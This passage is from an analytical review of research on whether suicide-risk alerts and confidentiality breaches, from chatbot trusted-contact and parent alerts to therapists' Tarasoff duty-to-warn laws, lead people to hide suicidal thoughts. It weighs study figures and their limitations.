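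The 3.4-point gap is the net result of many people answering the two measures differently, in both directions. Of those who reported suicidal thoughts on the measure without consequences, 61.5% denied them on the measure with consequences, while 39% of those who reported them on the measure with consequences denied them on the other. About 45 people reported suicidal thoughts only on the measure without consequences, about 18 only on the measure with consequences, and about 29 on both.

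The 18 people who admitted suicidal thoughts only on the form that military staff might see must have had reasons other than fear of a referral, such as the wording of the questions or a change of mind about what counts as a suicidal thought. If reasons like these also produced about 18 switches in the other direction, the remaining 27 or so people who switched that way may have done so because they feared a referral. They make up 36% of the 74 who reported suicidal thoughts when their answers had no consequences. The estimate is still uncertain because Anestis and Green gave everyone the two measures in the same order, so tiredness or reluctance to repeat an admission could account for part of the gap.

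Soldiers may also have more to lose than most people. According to Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*, soldiers back from deployment admitted to psychological trouble, and to wanting help, two to four times as often on anonymous tests as on the army's standard screening. Christopher Warner, one of the researchers, attributed this to worry about their careers and about how others would see them. A soldier's employer also provides the treatment. An adult who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts has no such worry if the alert goes to a friend they chose. A teenager whose parents may get the alert is closer to the soldier's position, because parents can take away a phone or insist on treatment.

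In *Inconsistencies in Self-Reports of Suicidal Ideation and Attempts Across Assessment Methods* (2021), Deming, Harris and colleagues asked 72 adults from the Boston area and 169 veterans about suicide in up to four ways: a telephone screening, a face-to-face interview, a questionnaire and an exit survey that participants sealed in an envelope. The researchers promised never to link the exit survey to anyone's name, and answers to it could not trigger a risk assessment.

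The clearest result concerns the veterans' suicide attempts. Of 123 veterans who denied a past attempt in the interview, 11 reported one in the envelope. Of 37 who reported an attempt in the interview, only one denied it in the envelope. Unlike in the National Guard, nearly all the veterans whose answers differed reported the attempt only in the envelope. A past attempt is also harder to forget or reinterpret than a passing thought. Overall, 47 veterans reported an attempt in the envelope and 37 in the interview, so the interview count was about a fifth lower.

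The results for suicidal thoughts are harder to interpret. The researchers had enrolled 77 depressed veterans as a comparison group because they denied ever having suicidal thoughts when screened by telephone, so later rates could only rise from zero. About 12% of these veterans then reported such thoughts in the interview, and 24% did so in the exit survey. The survey question was also broad. It covered even a single past thought of killing themselves, so people who would not call themselves suicidal could answer yes.

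In the exit survey, at most 2.4% of any group wrote that they had deliberately answered inaccurately. None of the 20 veterans whose answers about suicidal thoughts were inconsistent wrote this, though nine had found it hard to pick an answer that described them. Deming and colleagues could not establish why the answers differed, but people may be unsure what to count. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* supports this explanation. Adolescents who had recorded suicidal thoughts on their phones were more likely to leave them out later if the thoughts had been rare or weak. Some apparent concealment may therefore be people deciding that such thoughts don't count.

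### Patients who told an assistant but not their clinician

Bloch-Elkouby, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2023), in *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent?*, compared what 780 psychiatric outpatients in New York told their clinician with what they told a research assistant up to two weeks later. Eighty-one patients (10.4%) disclosed suicidal intent only to the assistant, 44 (5.6%) only to the clinician, and 16 (2.1%) to both. In total, 97 patients told an assistant and 60 told their clinician, which is 38% fewer.

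Patients disclosed more to the assistants than to the clinicians, even though the assistants had told them at the start that they would inform the clinicians about anyone at high risk of imminent suicidal behaviour. Fear that a clinician would send them to hospital therefore doesn't easily explain the difference. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues suggest that patients saw the assistants as far removed from their treatment, and that the assistants may have shown more empathy because they were in no hurry and weren't responsible for the patients' lives. A chatbot is also in no hurry, and this result suggests that warning users that others may be informed need not cancel that advantage.

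The comparison has other weaknesses. Clinicians recorded whether the patient expressed intent to end their life at some point, while assistants asked whether the patient had suicidal thoughts with some intention of acting on them. Every patient saw the clinician first, and some may have been more willing to discuss suicide by their second interview. Most of the clinicians were trainees. Only 16 of the 141 patients who disclosed intent to either interviewer told both, which suggests that the interviews differed in what they measured as well as in how much patients trusted the interviewer.

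### Phone surveys with staff watching

Suicide researchers often ask people to rate their thoughts on a phone several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment. Some teams read the answers as they arrive and contact anyone who seems to be in danger. Their participants are in a fairly similar position to chatbot users whose messages may lead to an alert, and they report their current thoughts, often while alone.

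Bentley, Millner and colleagues (2023), in *Intervening on High-Risk Responses During Ecological Momentary Assessment of Suicidal Thoughts*, analysed one such study of 198 adults and 236 adolescents who had recently been to hospital with suicidal thoughts. For three months, their phones prompted them six times a day to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they intended to kill themselves that day. At enrolment, the researchers told participants that staff would phone them if worried about their safety, and would also phone a parent if the participant was an adolescent. The researchers did not say which answers would lead to a call.

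A rating of 8 or more triggered messages that said staff might soon phone, asked whether the person was going to kill themselves that day, and offered their safety plan or advice to seek help. Staff called after three hours on average, and for adolescents they called a parent first. Participants could press a "back" button and change the rating before submitting the survey.

People lowered 22% of their ratings of 8 or more, excluding plain mistakes. Adults lowered 10% of theirs and adolescents 43%. They most often changed the rating to 7, the highest below the threshold for a call, which looks like an attempt to avoid the call. Some may instead have reconsidered when the app asked them the question so directly. The app had already notified staff of the original rating, so lowering it did not hide it.

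The gap between adults and adolescents would make sense if young people fear a call to their parents more than adults fear a call to themselves. But the adolescents came from a psychiatric ward and the adults mostly from an emergency department, so the groups differed in more than who would get the call. Only 31 people lowered a rating, 23 of them adolescents. Bentley and colleagues' estimate of the difference between the age groups is therefore imprecise, with a plausible range for the odds ratio from about 3 to nearly 1,500.

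After allowing for the gradual drop in answers over the three months, participants were about as likely to complete a survey after staff first contacted them as before. Bentley and colleagues had expected them to be less likely to do so after contact.

The researchers also tested whether people gave lower ratings after a call. If calls made people cautious, the rating after an 8 should be lower than the pattern at 5, 6 and 7 would predict. It was lower by 0.44 points, just short of statistical significance. But the rating before an 8 was also lower than expected, by 0.47 points, and a call can't change an answer someone gave before it. The dip afterwards may reflect how quickly strong suicidal intent rises and subsides. Among the 29 people with exactly one high rating, though, the drop afterwards was 1.42 points and the result for the rating before the high one was weaker, so the calls may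 have had some effect on them.

Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, asked participants whether they had held back. Their study prompted adults with recent suicidal thoughts to answer surveys three times a day for 30 days. If someone rated their wish to die, or their thoughts of taking their life, at 3 or more out of 5, staff tried to reach them within 12 hours. Staff took no further action after three unanswered attempts. Of the 81 participants who later remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had hidden or understated them at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly.

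The 59% is the share of people who held back at any time during a month of surveys, while Bentley and colleagues' 22% is a share of high ratings, so the two aren't directly comparable. Knorr and Ammerman think their figure was also higher because their lower threshold led staff to phone people who were not in immediate danger. Their study had no unmonitored group, so it can't show how many people would have understated their thoughts to an app that nobody was watching.

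Among the 49 people who had thought about hiding suicidal thoughts altogether, 80% said they did not want the researchers to contact them, 55% feared that the police or another emergency service would check on them, and about a third feared involuntary hospitalisation. The questionnaire offered only these reasons and "other", so it may have missed shame, as McGillivray and colleagues' list may have. Six of the 49 wrote in feelings such as guilt, embarrassment or being a burden.

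The fears went well beyond what happened. Staff carried out 78 checks with 33 people, and none led to police involvement or to hospital. The researchers had explained the procedure in detail, including that survey answers alone would not lead to a visit from emergency services. Even so, half of those who considered hiding their thoughts were afraid of such a visit. Accurately telling people that the consequences are mild may reassure them less than a company might hope, though better wording might help.

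The most common objection was to being contacted at all. The prospect of a call from the research team was enough to make people hold back, even though the call itself would not inform anyone else. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature at first leads only to a message from a worried friend, but that could put people off in the same way, even if they don't fear being hospitalized.

Three months later, Knorr and Ammerman asked participants what would have made them comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts. Of the 43 who gave a usable answer, 23 said they would be fully comfortable only without some of the safety procedures, such as calls from staff or visits from emergency services. But three said that knowing the team would check on them had made reporting easier. Some chatbot users may likewise write about suicide partly in the hope that somebody will notice.

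### How large the effect is

The studies that tested a more private condition against a less private one can be compared by the relative fall in disclosure, meaning the percentage by which the disclosure rate was lower under the less private condition. This is the closest these studies come to measuring suppression.

| Study and outcome | More private | Less private | Fall in points | Relative fall |
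|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues: would return to the doctor (full promise or limited promise) | 72% | 62% | 10 | 14% |
| Ford and colleagues: would disclose sensitive matters (either promise or none) | 46.5% | 39% | 8 | 16% |
| Deming and colleagues: veterans reporting a suicide attempt (sealed survey or interview) | 29% | 23% | 6 | 21% |
| Anestis and Green: National Guard members reporting suicidal thoughts (no referral or possible referral) | 9.4% | 6.0% | 3 | 36% |
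| Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues: outpatients disclosing intent (assistant or clinician) | 12.4% | 7.7% | 5 | 38% |
| Lothen-Kline and colleagues: adolescents reporting suicidal thoughts (promise or warning about parents) | 8% | 1% | 7 | 88% |

The share of people who disclosed fell by between 3 and 10 percentage points in every study, which makes the studies look more alike than they are. Suicidal thoughts are uncommon in most samples, so a fall of a few points can mean that a large share of the people who have them did not disclose them. The relative fall matters most for the argument about alerts, which concerns people who would otherwise have disclosed.

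The three studies in the middle of the table are the most useful guide because they recorded real answers about suicide and compared answers from the same person. Their figures lie between 20% and 40%. Part of each gap comes from wording, question order or the interviewer's manner, so fear of consequences probably accounts for less than the full gap. A fair guess is that disclosure would fall by 10% to 30% among adults who know that an honest answer may bring someone to their door. The evidence is thinner for teenagers whose parents would be told, but it points to a larger drop.

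Even the lower end of that range matters if companies rarely send alerts. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a company sent alerts for 2% of the users who still disclosed. If alerts silenced 10% of users, each alert would have to do about 5.6 times as much good as each lost disclosure did harm for the policy to break even. If they silenced 30%, it would have to do about 21 times as much. If the company sent alerts for 20% of the users who still disclosed, these ratios would fall to about 0.6 and 2.1. But a company can reach 20% only by lowering its threshold, and Knorr and Ammerman's study suggests that a low threshold may itself make more people hold back.

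### Who falls silent

The damage also depends on whether the people who stop confiding are the ones in most danger. The evidence on this is divided. In Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues' study, patients who told only the assistant were more anxious than those who told only the clinician, and more depressed, averaging 1.37 against 1.01 on a depression scale from 0 to 3. This fits the fear that alerts would miss the people they were designed for, although the assistants' long questionnaires may have led anxious patients to disclose more.

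Knorr and Ammerman found that participants who reported suicidal thoughts more often during the study were more likely to consider holding back. But those who did hold back had, on average, had such thoughts less often over their lives, which suggests that suicidal thoughts may be harder to admit for people who are new to them. Younger participants were more likely both to consider holding back and to do so. In Bentley and colleagues' study, adolescents lowered their ratings more often than adults. Youth is therefore the most consistent sign that someone will hold back when others are watching. Meta's alerts and OpenAI's alerts to parents both apply to young users.

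### Imagining, answering a form and talking in a crisis

A pupil imagining a doctor, a soldier filling in a form and a person writing to a chatbot at night face different decisions. Hypothetical answers can exaggerate the effect of a warning, because people like to think of themselves as careful, or understate it, because an imaginary doctor can't tell their parents. The smallest relative falls in the table came from hypothetical answers. This may be because most of the pupils in Ford and colleagues' trial had nothing serious to hide, in which case the trial is weak evidence about the few who did.

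A form has real consequences, but it also asks about suicide directly. To hide suicidal thoughts, a person has to give a false answer, and some people who would never raise the subject will not lie about it. In a chat, a user can talk about work or insomnia and leave suicide out, so chatbots may lose more disclosures than forms do unless the chatbot asks. Some of the young Australians who hid suicidal thoughts from their clinician said they did so because the clinician had never asked.

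People also gain little from ticking a box for a researcher, whereas a user who writes to a chatbot wants something from the conversation, such as comfort or help getting through the night, and that need may outweigh a warning. In most of these studies, people knew the consequences when they answered, while a ChatGPT user may have agreed to a trusted contact months earlier and forgotten about it. A user who has forgotten won't hold back because of the warning, but won't be prepared for the message to their contact either.

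Bentley and colleagues enrolled only volunteers who agreed to have their phone surveys monitored and to name someone whom staff could contact. People who objected could decline, as adults can with Trusted Contact, so the results for adults are a reasonable guide to that feature. They are less of a guide to China's rules, which require people to give a contact before using a companion chatbot.

Bentley and colleagues' study comes closest to capturing a crisis, because its participants gave their highest ratings when they intended to kill themselves that day. Its pop-up messages also resemble the notice that ChatGPT shows adults after detecting a serious concern. In both cases, people disclose first and learn a moment later that someone may contact them. Adults in the study left about nine in ten of their high ratings unchanged, which is encouraging for the adult version of ChatGPT's alerts.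 OpenAI describes no such notice for teenagers, so any who confide less because of the alerts would do so in later conversations.

The nine-in-ten figure covers only ratings that people submitted. Just 62 of the 434 participants ever submitted a rating of 8 or more, although all had recently been in hospital with suicidal thoughts. Bentley and colleagues note that some may have avoided high ratings from the start because they knew staff would step in. Similarly, OpenAI could count the users who wrote about suicide and then called it a joke when the notice appeared, but not those who avoided the subject because they remembered the trusted contact.

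## What people do after their confidence has been broken

Most people in those studies were reacting to a breach of confidence that might happen to them. People whose therapist has already told their parents may react differently. Someone who feared a visit from the police may be relieved if a parent only asks a worried question, while someone who expected secrecy may decide never to confide in anyone again.

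Fear of alerts can affect every user who knows about them, but only users whose cases the company escalates experience one. In the earlier invented example, fear stopped 50 of 1,000 people from confiding, and the company sent about 19 alerts. If half of the people behind those alerts never confided again, about ten more people would fall silent. If the company instead escalated 20% of the 950 people who still confided, it would send 190 alerts, and the same reaction would silence 95 people, almost twice as many as fear did. How people respond to a real alert therefore matters most for services with a low threshold for sending one, such as those that alert parents.

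### Teenagers whose therapists told their parents

The most detailed evidence comes from *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021), a study of Americans aged 13 to 17 recruited through Instagram advertisements. All of them had received mental health treatment and had a history of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury, which here means hurting oneself without wanting to die. Almost all (98%) had had suicidal thoughts, and 55% had attempted suicide. The researchers did not ask for parents' consent, so teenagers could take part without their parents knowing.

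The reason participants chose most often for not being honest with a therapist was worry that the therapist would tell their parents. Other leading reasons were fear of hospital, fear of worrying their parents, shame, and fear that the therapist would assume they were suicidal at that moment. Worry about parents being told was also the most common reason they chose for not being honest with their regular doctors. Mirichlis, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to Youth Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors*, sorted what 292 adolescents wrote about not telling a therapist into six main categories, one of which they called "Agency Theft". The label suggests that some of them feared losing control over what happened next, whoever found out.

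Fox and colleagues then asked whether a therapist had ever actually breached confidentiality. They called a breach collaborative if the therapist told a parent with the teenager's permission or helped the teenager tell the parent, and non-collaborative if the therapist told a parent without permission or forced the teenager to tell them.

| Breaches experienced | Adolescents | Hiding things from a therapist because of past bad experiences | Self-rated likelihood of telling a therapist in future |
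|---|---|---|---|
| Only non-collaborative | 64 | Most often of the four groups | Lowest of the four groups |
| Both kinds | 456 | More often than those with no breach | No different from those with no breach |
| Only collaborative | 155 | Less often than the 64 | Higher than the 64 |
| None | 103 | Less often than the 64 | Higher than the 64 |

The 64 adolescents whose breaches were all non-collaborative hid things most often and rated themselves least likely to tell a therapist in future. The 456 with both collaborative and non-collaborative breaches, more than half of the 778 adolescents, hid things more often than those with no breach, but did not rate themselves less likely to tell a therapist in future. The drop in willingness to tell a therapist was therefore limited to the first group, 8% of the total.

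The question about hiding was biased toward finding a difference. It asked how often participants had hidden things, lied or avoided the subject because of bad experiences with telling therapists. Teenagers whose therapists had never told a parent had fewer such experiences, so they were almost bound to score lower. The question about the future doesn't have this bias, but it only measures what teenagers expected to do.

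Fox and colleagues also asked participants whether the breaches had harmed, helped or made no difference to parts of their lives. When they combined the 64 with the 456, harm was the most common answer on every item, including trust in professionals, honesty with therapists and parents, depression, self-worth and urges to hurt themselves. Among the 155 who had only collaborative breaches, most answers about relationships and symptoms were "no impact", and many said they had become more open in therapy and keener to go.

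The results for the 456 look inconsistent, since many of them reported harm to their honesty but the group did not expect to disclose less than others. This may be because the question about harm asks people to compare themselves with their own past, while the rating of expected disclosure compares one group with another. Teenagers who have let a therapist tell their parents at least once may be more open than average to begin with, so they could lose some trust and still be as open as those who had no breach. Alternatively, a good experience with one therapist may have partly repaired the damage done by another.

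Fox and colleagues report that 48% of participants had experienced at least one non-collaborative breach, but in their four groups the figure was 67% (520 of 778 people). If 520 people were 48% of the participants, there must have been about 1,083 in total, a number the paper does not state. The extra 300 or so may have been teenagers who had never told a therapist anything that could be passed on. If so, 67% is the better guide to what happens to those who do confide. Both figures probably overstate how common these breaches are, because the advertisements invited teenagers to share experiences of therapy, and those with a grievance had more reason to respond.

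### Did the breach cause the harm?

Clinicians disagree about when a breach of confidentiality is justified, but Fox and colleagues cite research in which psychologists who treat children found breaches more acceptable when the suicidal behaviour was more recent and frequent. Teenagers in the most danger are therefore more likely to have their parents told against their wishes, and they are also more likely to be depressed later whatever the therapist does. Fox and colleagues compared the groups without adjusting for how ill the teenagers had been.

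A teenager's relationship with their parents can also affect whether a breach is collaborative. A teenager with kind parents may readily agree to a therapist telling them. One who expects anger is likely to refuse, and a therapist who thinks the danger is serious may then tell the parents anyway. The bad relationship would have existed before the breach. Collaborative breaches may go well partly because the teenagers were already nearly ready to tell their parents. The survey therefore can't show how the 64 would have fared if their therapists had worked harder to get their agreement.

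The survey also relied on memory, since participants answered once about their whole history of treatment. A teenager who is now angry with a therapist may remember being pressured, while a happier one may remember being helped. The survey did not establish the order of events either, so some participants may have been hiding things before any breach.

People who died can't answer a survey, and survivors can't report that a therapist prevented their suicide by phoning a parent, because they don't know what would have happened without the call. Fox and colleagues' questions could measure lost trust and worse symptoms, but not whether a breach prevented a suicide, which is the main benefit a therapist hopes for.

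In a psychological autopsy of a youth suicide, researchers interview people who knew the young person. *Additional Value of Peer Informants in Psychological Autopsy Studies of Youth Suicides* found that friends gave different information from parents on matters such as social media and family relations. If a young person had stopped confiding in their family after a breach of confidence, friends might know this when the parents did not.

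Interviews give some reason to think that breaches cause harm. *A Matter of Trust* reports interviews with minors in treatment, most of whom had learned of a breach by chance, for instance when a parent mentioned something that only the therapist had known. Some then withheld information or told the therapist "strategic" stories. The minors accepted that a therapist has to tell somebody when a patient is in danger, but wanted the therapist to make this clear beforehand. They linked their later silence to the breach, so the severity of their problems alone can't explain it. But a handful of interviews can't show how often this happens.

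It is uncertain how far any of this applies to chatbots. A teenager usually sees a therapist again after a breach, and the therapist can explain it. A chatbot user can leave at once for another service, so the loss of confidence may be greater. But an alert triggered by an automated system may feel less like a betrayal than one from a person the teenager trusted. OpenAI and Meta do not describe asking teenagers for permission before alerting a parent, so those alerts resemble non-collaborative breaches even when the teenager had agreed to supervision.

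### How the person who finds out reacts

Some of the harm or benefit of a breach comes from the conversation that follows between the person at risk and whoever has been told. *Disclosures of self-injurious thoughts and behaviors to parents* (2023) analysed what 1,495 adolescents wrote about how their parents had learned of their suicidal thoughts or self-injury through therapy. Some wrote that their parents took their feelings seriously, and others that their parents dismissed them. Parents also arranged treatment, or restricted the adolescent's access to people, places and activities. In some accounts it was unclear whether the therapist had acted with permission, so Fox and colleagues' tick-boxes may have made these events look more clear-cut than they were. The largest sample in Fox and colleagues' paper also has 1,495 adolescents, which suggests that both papers draw on the same survey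 and should not count as independent evidence.

Teenagers in China interviewed for *The dynamic developmental process of adolescent non-suicidal self-injury disclosure* often met criticism when their families learned of their self-injury. One said her mother's response "felt more like criticism" than comfort. The study was small and qualitative, and it concerned self-injury without suicidal intent, but it is a reason for caution about China's rule on contacting guardians, because a guardian may respond badly even when the rule is followed.

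Well-meant reactions can also silence people. In *An interpretive phenomenological inquiry of family and friend reactions to suicide disclosure*, Frey and colleagues interviewed 40 people who had survived a suicide attempt. Participants concluded that they had to hide suicidal behaviour when relatives and friends avoided the subject or watched them too closely. They got a different impression from relatives and friends who asked questions and projected strength. A parent who gets an alert and starts checking on the child every hour may teach the child to hide things better.

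Sullivan, Rombola and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Perceived Responses to Suicide-Related Disclosure on Future Suicide Ideation*, recruited 119 people aged 12 to 19 who had come to hospitals and clinics after suicidal thoughts or an attempt, and followed them for a year. Of these, 47 had not disclosed, 51 had disclosed and described the response as supportive, and 21 had disclosed and described it as unsupportive. The supported group had lower odds of a suicide attempt over the following 12 months than the unsupported group, but the two did not differ in suicidal ideation three months into the study. Among those who had disclosed, only a sense of not belonging predicted later ideation.

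Unlike in Fox and colleagues' survey, the adolescents in this study described the response before the researchers counted later attempts, so a later attempt could not affect the description. But only 21 people had received an unsupportive response, and their families may have differed in many other ways. If a supportive response does prevent attempts, it does so without much reducing suicidal thoughts, perhaps because someone who has been listened to is more likely to ask for help in a crisis.

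Those adolescents had also made the disclosure themselves, and people tend to tell those they expect to be kind. Even so, nearly three in ten of those who disclosed met an unsupportive response. The proportion could easily be higher for alerts, which go to whichever parent has linked an account. A bad response may also do lasting harm. Choe, Lengua and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Adolescents' Comfort in Disclosing to Caregivers Predicts Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* that helping adolescents feel comfortable confiding in caregivers could prevent suicidal thoughts and behaviour. An alert that starts an argument may make them less comfortable doing so.

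### Evidence that telling someone protects people

The best evidence for involving other people is a randomised trial. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019) describes 448 patients aged 13 to 17 in two American psychiatric units, all of whom had attempted suicide or seriously considered it in the past four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to a programme on top of their usual treatment. These adolescents nominated an average of 3.4 adults each from their family, school or community. The adults attended a session on the adolescent's problems and treatment plan, the warning signs of suicide and how to talk to a teenager. They kept in regular contact with the adolescent for three months, and staff phoned the adults every week.

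After six weeks the programme group had fewer suicidal thoughts than the control group. After a year the groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts, attempts or depression. The researchers checked death records 11 to 14 years after the trial began and found that 13 of the 225 adolescents in the control group had died (5.8%), compared with two of the 223 in the programme (0.9%). That is about one fewer death for every 20 adolescents in the programme.

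Most of the difference came from drug-related deaths. Three people in the control group and one in the programme had died by suicide, too few to show an effect either way. It would also be surprising if a three-month programme with no measurable benefit after one year prevented so many deaths over the next decade. The researchers had not named total deaths as a primary outcome in advance, and Arnold Ventures warns that the result could be a false positive, although it judges the trial well conducted.

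The trial shows that telling adults about a suicidal teenager can be safe, and may save lives, when the teenager picks the adults and staff train and support them. It did not test telling adults against the teenager's wishes. The adolescents were already in hospital, so their parents usually knew of the danger. Adults nominated by ChatGPT users also get much less help, without the training session and weekly phone calls that adults in the trial received.

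The review *Suicide prevention program on suicidal behaviors and mental wellbeing* cites an earlier review that found benefits from equipping trusted adults to support young people at risk. It also reports that training parents and teachers to spot warning signs improves their knowledge, but that there is limited evidence it changes what they do. If knowing the signs doesn't change what adults do, the effect of an alert may depend heavily on the instructions that come with it.

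Alerts from a phone app are more like what chatbot companies do. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 American parents who had just received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, a paid app that uses AI to scan a child's text messages, web browsing and social media. The children were 14 on average. Before the alert, 69 parents (32%) hadn't known of a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. About 70% of parents saw the alert within five minutes.

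Most parents then acted much as a clinician might hope. The most common responses were telling the child they loved them and talking with the child to learn more. About three quarters asked directly about suicidal thoughts, nearly half limited the time the child spent alone, and about a third secured dangerous items at home, which is known to reduce suicide risk. Few punished the child, but nearly a third limited the child's phone use, which the child may well have seen as a punishment.

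In Burke and colleagues' survey, 62% of parents said the alert had improved their relationship with the child, and 35% said it had made no difference. But about a quarter said it had damaged the child's trust in them. The true share could be higher, because parents may not notice lost trust and the researchers did not ask the children. They also surveyed the parents within days of the alert, too soon to show whether the child would write about suicide again.

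The study's results are probably more positive than they would be for most families. Burke and colleagues left out parents who were not at all concerned after reading the alert, so the study provides little evidence about false alerts, which may annoy a child most. More than half of the parents had had suicidal thoughts themselves, and may have understood their children better than most parents would.

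These parents had received an average of about 15 suicide alerts each, which means many of their children kept writing things that triggered alerts after the first one. That is mildly reassuring, but some of the alerts were triggered by slang or by talk about someone else. The researchers also recruited only parents who had just received an alert. A child who stopped writing about suicide after the first alert, or moved to a device the app couldn't read, would have triggered no further alerts through which the parent could be recruited.

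Indirect evidence suggests that parents who know more can protect their children. Burke and colleagues cite a study of more than 6,000 young people in which closer parental monitoring predicted less self-harm later. They also cite an American survey of more than 17,000 high school students in which those who reported close monitoring reported fewer suicide attempts. Neither result shows that an alert would have the same effect. Parents often know what their children are doing because the children tell them, so a good relationship may explain both the monitoring and the lower risk.

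Clinicians' experience with another kind of breach also suggests that trust can survive. After the Tarasoff case in California, therapists in many American states became responsible for protecting people whom a patient threatens, often by warning them. *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim* reports interviews with 46 trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco, 22 of whom had given such a warning. The trainees said that in most cases the warning had little effect or a good effect on their relationship with the patient. But they were judging their own work, and the researchers did not ask the patients. Most of the warnings also concerned patients on wards or in emergency rooms, who may not have known the trainee for long.

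In *The Duty to Warn/Protect*, Carlson, Friedman and Riggert concluded from published cases and their own that warning a potential victim can help the therapy, especially if the patient takes part. The patients had threatened others rather than themselves, and the conclusion rests on selected cases. But the teenagers Fox and colleagues studied similarly reported that breaches involving parents rarely did harm if they had agreed to them or helped with them, and many of the teenagers were more open afterwards.

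## Whether reporting rules keep people away from help altogether

Most people in the studies so far had already talked to somebody, whether a therapist, a research assistant or a parent. The patient studies don't include people who never book an appointment because they hear that therapists report people. Those people may lose more than someone who softens an answer, because they get no treatment and nobody can raise an alert about them. The chatbot equivalent is a person who never tries one, or who uses it for homework and never brings up suicide.

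Researchers have to study whole populations to find the people whom reporting rules keep away from help. They can compare death rates, survey people whether or not they have sought care, or count how many people use a service before and after a rule changes. American laws on when therapists must act on a patient's threats are old enough for researchers to compare death rates.

### The Tarasoff rulings

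The laws go back to a killing at the University of California, Berkeley, which Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues (1993) recount in *Warning Third Parties*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student, told a university psychologist he planned to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff, a student who had rejected Poddar. The psychologist asked the police to help confine him. Officers took him into custody, decided he was not a danger and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar never went back to therapy, and he killed her that October.

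Her parents sued, and in 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that the therapists had a duty to warn her. The court also held that the police could be liable, because their bungled attempt to detain Poddar had put him off further treatment. After psychiatric associations objected, the court reheard the case and replaced its ruling in 1976. The new ruling held that the police had no duty, but that therapists had to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which could mean telling the victim or the police, or taking some other step. In these laws, "warn" means telling the potential victim, not telling patients in advance when others may hear what they say.

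In his 1976 dissent, Justice Clark argued that people would avoid therapy, hold back during it and trust their therapists less, so that fewer dangerous people would get effective treatment and violence might increase. The argument against chatbot alerts is the same, except that it concerns suicide instead of killing other people.

Other states adopted their own rules. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) cites a count by the economist Griffin Edwards. In 23 states a statute required therapists to warn or protect, and in 10 the courts had created a similar duty. Another 11 states allowed therapists to tell others but did not require it, and six gave no guidance.

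### Comparing states that changed their laws at different times

States with a mandatory law differ from states without one in many other ways, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Edwards instead relied on states having changed their laws in different years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state adopts a mandatory law and its homicide rate rises from 8.0 to 8.8 per 100,000 people, or 10%. Over the same years, the rate in a state without such a law rises from 10.0 to 10.5, or 5%. The first state's rate would probably have risen by roughly 5% without the law, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining five percentage points.

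Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, a doctoral dissertation, did this for all the states at once, using death certificates from 1981 to 2003. In simplified notation, the model is

ln(*h*) = *αm* + *βd* + *γX* + *s* + *y* + *e*.

Here *h* is the homicide rate in a given state and year. The variable *m* equals 1 if the state had a mandatory law that year and 0 if not, and *d* is defined the same way for laws that leave the decision to the therapist. *X* stands for other influences, such as unemployment, police spending and alcohol taxes. The term *s* accounts for whatever is constant about a state, *y* accounts for whatever happened nationwide in a year, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest, *α*, is roughly the proportional change in homicides that comes with a mandatory law.

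Edwards also separated laws by type. If the threat of reporting silences patients, a law that requires therapists to act should do more harm than one that only allows it. Legislators might require reporting because violence is rising, which would make the law look like the cause. Judges deciding a civil case about a therapist's duty have less reason to react to crime. Edwards found no statistically detectable difference between the effects of court-made laws and statutes, so a reaction to crime probably doesn't explain the result.

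*Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), the published version, estimated that mandatory reporting laws raised homicides by 5%. The dissertation shows how uncertain that figure is. Its estimate was about 6% (plausible range about zero to 12%) if a law counted from the year it passed, and just under 5% (1% to 9%) if it counted from its first full year. The estimated effect of laws that left the decision to therapists was close to zero, but the plausible range was about 10% either way, so the data can't establish that allowing therapists to report does less harm than requiring it.

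Some of the checks support Edwards's reading. Homicides did not rise in the two years before a law passed. Car theft, larceny and robbery were correlated with the laws about as often as expected by chance. Homicides by people who were not strangers to the victim rose 10% to 13%, more than homicides overall, which makes sense because the duty usually applies only when the therapist can identify the potential victim.

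One result fits the theory badly. In four states, courts had only indicated that they would adopt the duty if the right case came up. Killings by non-strangers fell there by 16% or more, an estimate over twice its standard error. With so few states, the fall may be due to chance, but it shows that four states can produce a large apparent effect opposite to the one the theory predicts.

The size of the rise in homicides is also hard to explain. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share is similar, killings by that group would have to increase by half to raise the total by 5%. Edwards answers that the laws also affect people who would otherwise have been treated, so the relevant group is larger. That is possible, but we can't tell from the homicide figures whether these people avoided therapists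 or therapists refused to treat them.

### The rise in teenage suicides

*Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) reports the finding closest to the worry about chatbots. Teenage suicides rose by about 9% in states with duty-to-warn laws, but adult suicides did not.

Edwards distinguishes two ways the laws could do harm. They could directly change what happens between a therapist and a patient who faces a credible threat of being reported, or they could indirectly make mental health services worse in general. Edwards uses teenage suicides to measure the direct effect and adult suicides to measure the indirect one, probably because the threat is more credible to a teenager, whose therapist can tell a parent who then decides what happens next. If the laws had damaged services for everyone, adult suicides should have risen too.

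The adult figures also help rule out some other explanations. A recession or a cut in state health spending would probably affect both adults and teenagers, so a rise among teenagers alone points to something specific to them. That could be the laws, but a change in those states' drinking laws, in access to guns or in what schools did about suicide could produce the same pattern.

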